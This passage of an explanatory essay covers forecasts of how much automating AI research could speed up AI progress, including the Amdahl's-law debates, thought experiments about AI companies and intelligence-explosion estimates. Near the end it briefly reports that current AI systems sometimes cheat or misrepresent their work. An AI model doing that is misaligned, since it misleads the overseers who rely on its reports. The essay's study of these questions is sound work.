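This is correct, although the formula alone limits the speedup to 2. If the AI chooses experiments that are three times as informative, researchers need only a third as many, and progress triples even if no experiment runs faster. The formula leaves out this gain because it assumes a fixed set of steps. The total gain is S multiplied by the gain per experiment. With S limited to 2, a multiplier of 25 requires experiments that are 12.5 times as informative, and a multiplier of 2,000 requires them to be 1,000 times as informative.

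Newman accepted that good choices can make up for some slow work, but he expected AI to learn to choose experiments well only long after it learned to run them. Lifland expected a smaller gap. He pointed to early signs that AI could judge research ideas, and he considered research taste one general skill, which a single slow activity is less likely to hold back.

In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days* (2025), Newman showed how such gains could multiply to 2,500, the speedup he gave for the end of the scenario. AI would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. If each factor were half as large, the product would be 156. And if 1% of the baseline effort didn't depend on the experiments, speeding up the rest 2,500 times would make the whole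 process only 96 times faster.

### When no step is left to people

Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the discussion of Newman's post, replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at the whole job, including whatever would otherwise hold it back. Then f is 1, and no steps are left to people. The speedup is limited to 1/r, where r now consists of the AI's own working time and any waiting.

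In the example with 200 activities, suppose AI is no better than people at the last ten but does them 30 times as fast. Those ten then shrink from 1% of the work to a thirtieth of 1%, and the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 times to 3,000 times.

Greenblatt's 3,000 also assumes that everything else takes no time. If AI does every step 30 times as fast, S is 30, which is enough for the forecast's multiplier of 25 but not for 250. Greenblatt expected AI systems to run at about 100 times human speed by the time the multiplier reached 1,000. The remaining factor of ten would have to come from better work or from more copies working at once.

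Waiting lowers the limit further. If 5% of the baseline time was spent waiting for computations that nobody can shorten, and AI did the rest 30 times as fast, the overall speedup S would be about 12. A speedup of 250 is possible only if such waiting took less than 0.4% of the baseline time.

Greenblatt therefore thought sceptics should argue about computing power, not about tasks that are hard to automate. He asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast. Mathematics needs almost no computing power for experiments, and he expected it to advance more than a thousand times faster. In AI research, the gain would depend on how much more such researchers could learn from the same computers.

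Greenblatt guessed that it could be over a hundred times more. The best employee of an AI company perhaps uses computing power ten times as well as the typical one. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best employee by twice that gap, which is two tenfold steps, or a factor of a hundred. This estimate extends a rough guess about people far beyond the human range, and Greenblatt thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high. He also thought the forecast overestimated how long people would need without AI, which partly offsets the high multipliers.

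### What Newman conceded

Newman summarised the exchange in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do. The forecasters meant one that does every activity involved in making better models, so he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached a milestone.

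The broader definition also makes the milestones harder to reach. If AI does its share of the work 30 times as fast, S is 7.7 when f is 0.9 and 19 when f is 0.98. It reaches 25 only when f is above 0.993. The dispute therefore shifted to how long the last few activities will take to automate. Companies also have to automate these activities without a superhuman AI researcher, because none will exist until that work is finished.

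Lifland expected AI to take over the last activities soon after coding. He reasoned that a coding project that takes months involves vague goals and judgements that are hard to check, so an AI that can handle it should be able to handle much of the other work too. Newman wasn't convinced, because AI systems did much better on benchmarks than in real jobs. He wanted somebody to list everything that goes into making a new model, including the datasets, tests and simulated environments that specialised fields such as health care may need.

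Newman still doubted the largest multipliers, because at 2,000 times the old pace even a minor shortage of computing power, data or human expertise would matter unless the AI could find a way around it. In his later essay he added another limit, feedback from real use, which can't arrive faster than events happen. For example, when the self-driving car company Waymo rented a car park next to apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which apparently nobody on the development team had foreseen.

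He had also argued that complex projects nearly always take longer than planned. Lifland answered that his own mistake had been to expect progress to take longer than it did. Three years earlier, his median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence had been around 2060, but it was now about 2031.

Even a multiplier of 5 is hard to reach, as Newman points out in a later essay. Automating 80% of the work isn't enough, because research also needs computing power and data. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, researchers would have to work 19 times as fast, which requires automating at least 95% of the work.

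### Full automation without a runaway loop

Greenblatt has since argued that full automation would speed up AI progress considerably even if the feedback loop did not sustain itself. He cites a run of the AI Futures Model in which the loop falls just short of sustaining itself. In that run, AI still makes a little more than two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in the year after full automation.

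Over the same year, the multiplier for software research rises from 24 to 270, while progress only doubles. The multiplier can be that high because it compares AI with what people alone could achieve at that point, when the easy improvements are gone. A multiplier of 250 therefore doesn't mean that 250 years of progress at today's pace happen in one year.

A reader's calculation shows how a feedback loop can speed up progress even if its gains shrink each round. Suppose each software improvement makes AI researchers better enough to produce another improvement two thirds as large. The total is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …, or three times the original improvement. If the research workforce also grows twice as fast as before, and labour and computing power matter equally, software improves 4.5 times as fast. If half of AI progress previously came from more computing power, overall progress is then a little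 under three times as fast. If each further improvement is only half as large as the one before, overall progress is twice as fast.

Earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements before full automation, so the jump at that point would be smaller than if people had been working unaided until then. Computing power may also be growing more slowly by that time, which would lower the pace of progress that the speedup multiplies.

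Another participant in that discussion thought full automation might bring no speedup. Today's AI systems reason quickly, but they acquire deep new skills only when a company trains the next model. If research requires many such skills, one after another, AI could do every step and still be slow. In the formula, f would be 1, but r would also be close to 1. Greenblatt replied that this sounded more like 98% automation, because an AI that could do everything within the current methods would probably also find better ones.

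### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt has also estimated the speedup with a thought experiment about three companies. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. SlowCorp has the same total computing power as NormalCorp, but a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than the typical researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much working time as NormalCorp, 50 times as many staff and only world-class researchers, like a company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person.

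Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, full automation should make progress at least ten times faster, and his best guess was 20 times.

The formula gives a reason to doubt that slowdowns and speedups are symmetric. Suppose half of NormalCorp's time goes to computations whose length doesn't depend on the staff. A project would take 25.5 times as long if the staff worked 50 times more slowly, but would go only about twice as fast if they worked 50 times faster. That 50-fold increase in working speed could by itself make projects 20 times faster only if waiting for computations took up no more than about 3% of NormalCorp's time.

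Greenblatt considered whether the comparison might be lopsided by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. NormalCorp would look to them the way AutomatedCorp looks to people. They would be wrong to expect little from NormalCorp, so people may be wrong to expect little from AutomatedCorp. But if waiting takes half of NormalCorp's time, it takes only 2% of the aliens' time, and both the company and the aliens could measure this. A better argument for symmetry is that companies can change their methods to wait less. Computing power for AI research grew about ten-million-fold in 12 years, and researchers found ways to use it.

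Readers raised two further objections:

- SlowCorp would do badly partly because its methods developed in a world with far more labour per computer. A company that had always had SlowCorp's resources would have found better ways to use them, and nobody can say how much slower it would be.
- A thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reader who raised this thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that, even with the harshest penalty he had heard of, 50 times as many workers are worth about five times as much labour, and AutomatedCorp's staff are also 50 times as fast.

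### How much research can happen at once

Trammell (2026) developed the point about duplicated insights in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. A factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

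Trammell thinks there is a limit, at any given time, to how much adding researchers or engineers can speed up progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. In AI research, some computations have to wait for earlier ones. Researchers must also avoid repeating each other's work, which may be hard for copies of the same AI because they share its biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

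This resembles Amdahl's case against parallel computers, with researchers in place of processors. But Trammell's limit can rise as tools improve. What happens after full automation depends on how fast it rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the amount of research labour, it never holds progress back.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, only later.
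- If it rises just fast enough for steady growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and observing when extra agents stop helping. He expects automation to bring one large jump either way, because AI researchers can share code and records without years of training.

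### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, while the supply of computing power kept growing at its usual rate.

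With 900 times as much labour, the five expected AI progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious thought three years of progress would take two years, and the most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would take three. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. If everything except waiting goes 30 times as fast, waiting must take up 48% of the baseline time for an overall speedup of 2, and less than 2% for a speedup of 20.

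They also disagreed about how much of the waiting better work could remove. One thought that allocating people and computers better could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while another said allocation didn't matter very much. Several hoped to replace large experiments with small ones, but some methods work only at large scale. For example, one researcher said that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2 even though it works well with GPT-3.

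Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25, for AI researchers with the same speed and numbers, is higher than every estimate in the range, but their AIs also have the skill of the best human researchers. The sample is small and biased, with five people drawn from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade, so their low estimates are more notable.

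### How near full automation may be

In September 2026, 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that AI systems are on track to do most AI research, and "possibly all of it", within a few years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that years of progress might then take months or less.

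Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, to tasks of several months by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative. AI would still fail half the tasks of that length. They add that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

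One estimate of the speedup after full automation is based on earlier measurements of how strongly software progress responds to research effort. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

This calculation leaves out limits from computing power and data. The estimates behind it are also uncertain. For two of the three fields of AI research they cover, the 90% intervals include values at which progress would slow down instead.

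Waiting is also a problem here because a large training run can take three months or more, much longer than five weeks. Companies could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or find ways to train with less computation, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these approaches can help. They have no direct evidence of how much such long processes would slow progress.

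On the question Newman and the forecasters left open, Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which AI research accelerates even though some tasks are hard to automate, provided that both software and hardware research are automated fast enough. They have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much these would slow progress. Most of that information exists only inside AI companies, and they want governments to consider requiring the companies to report it.
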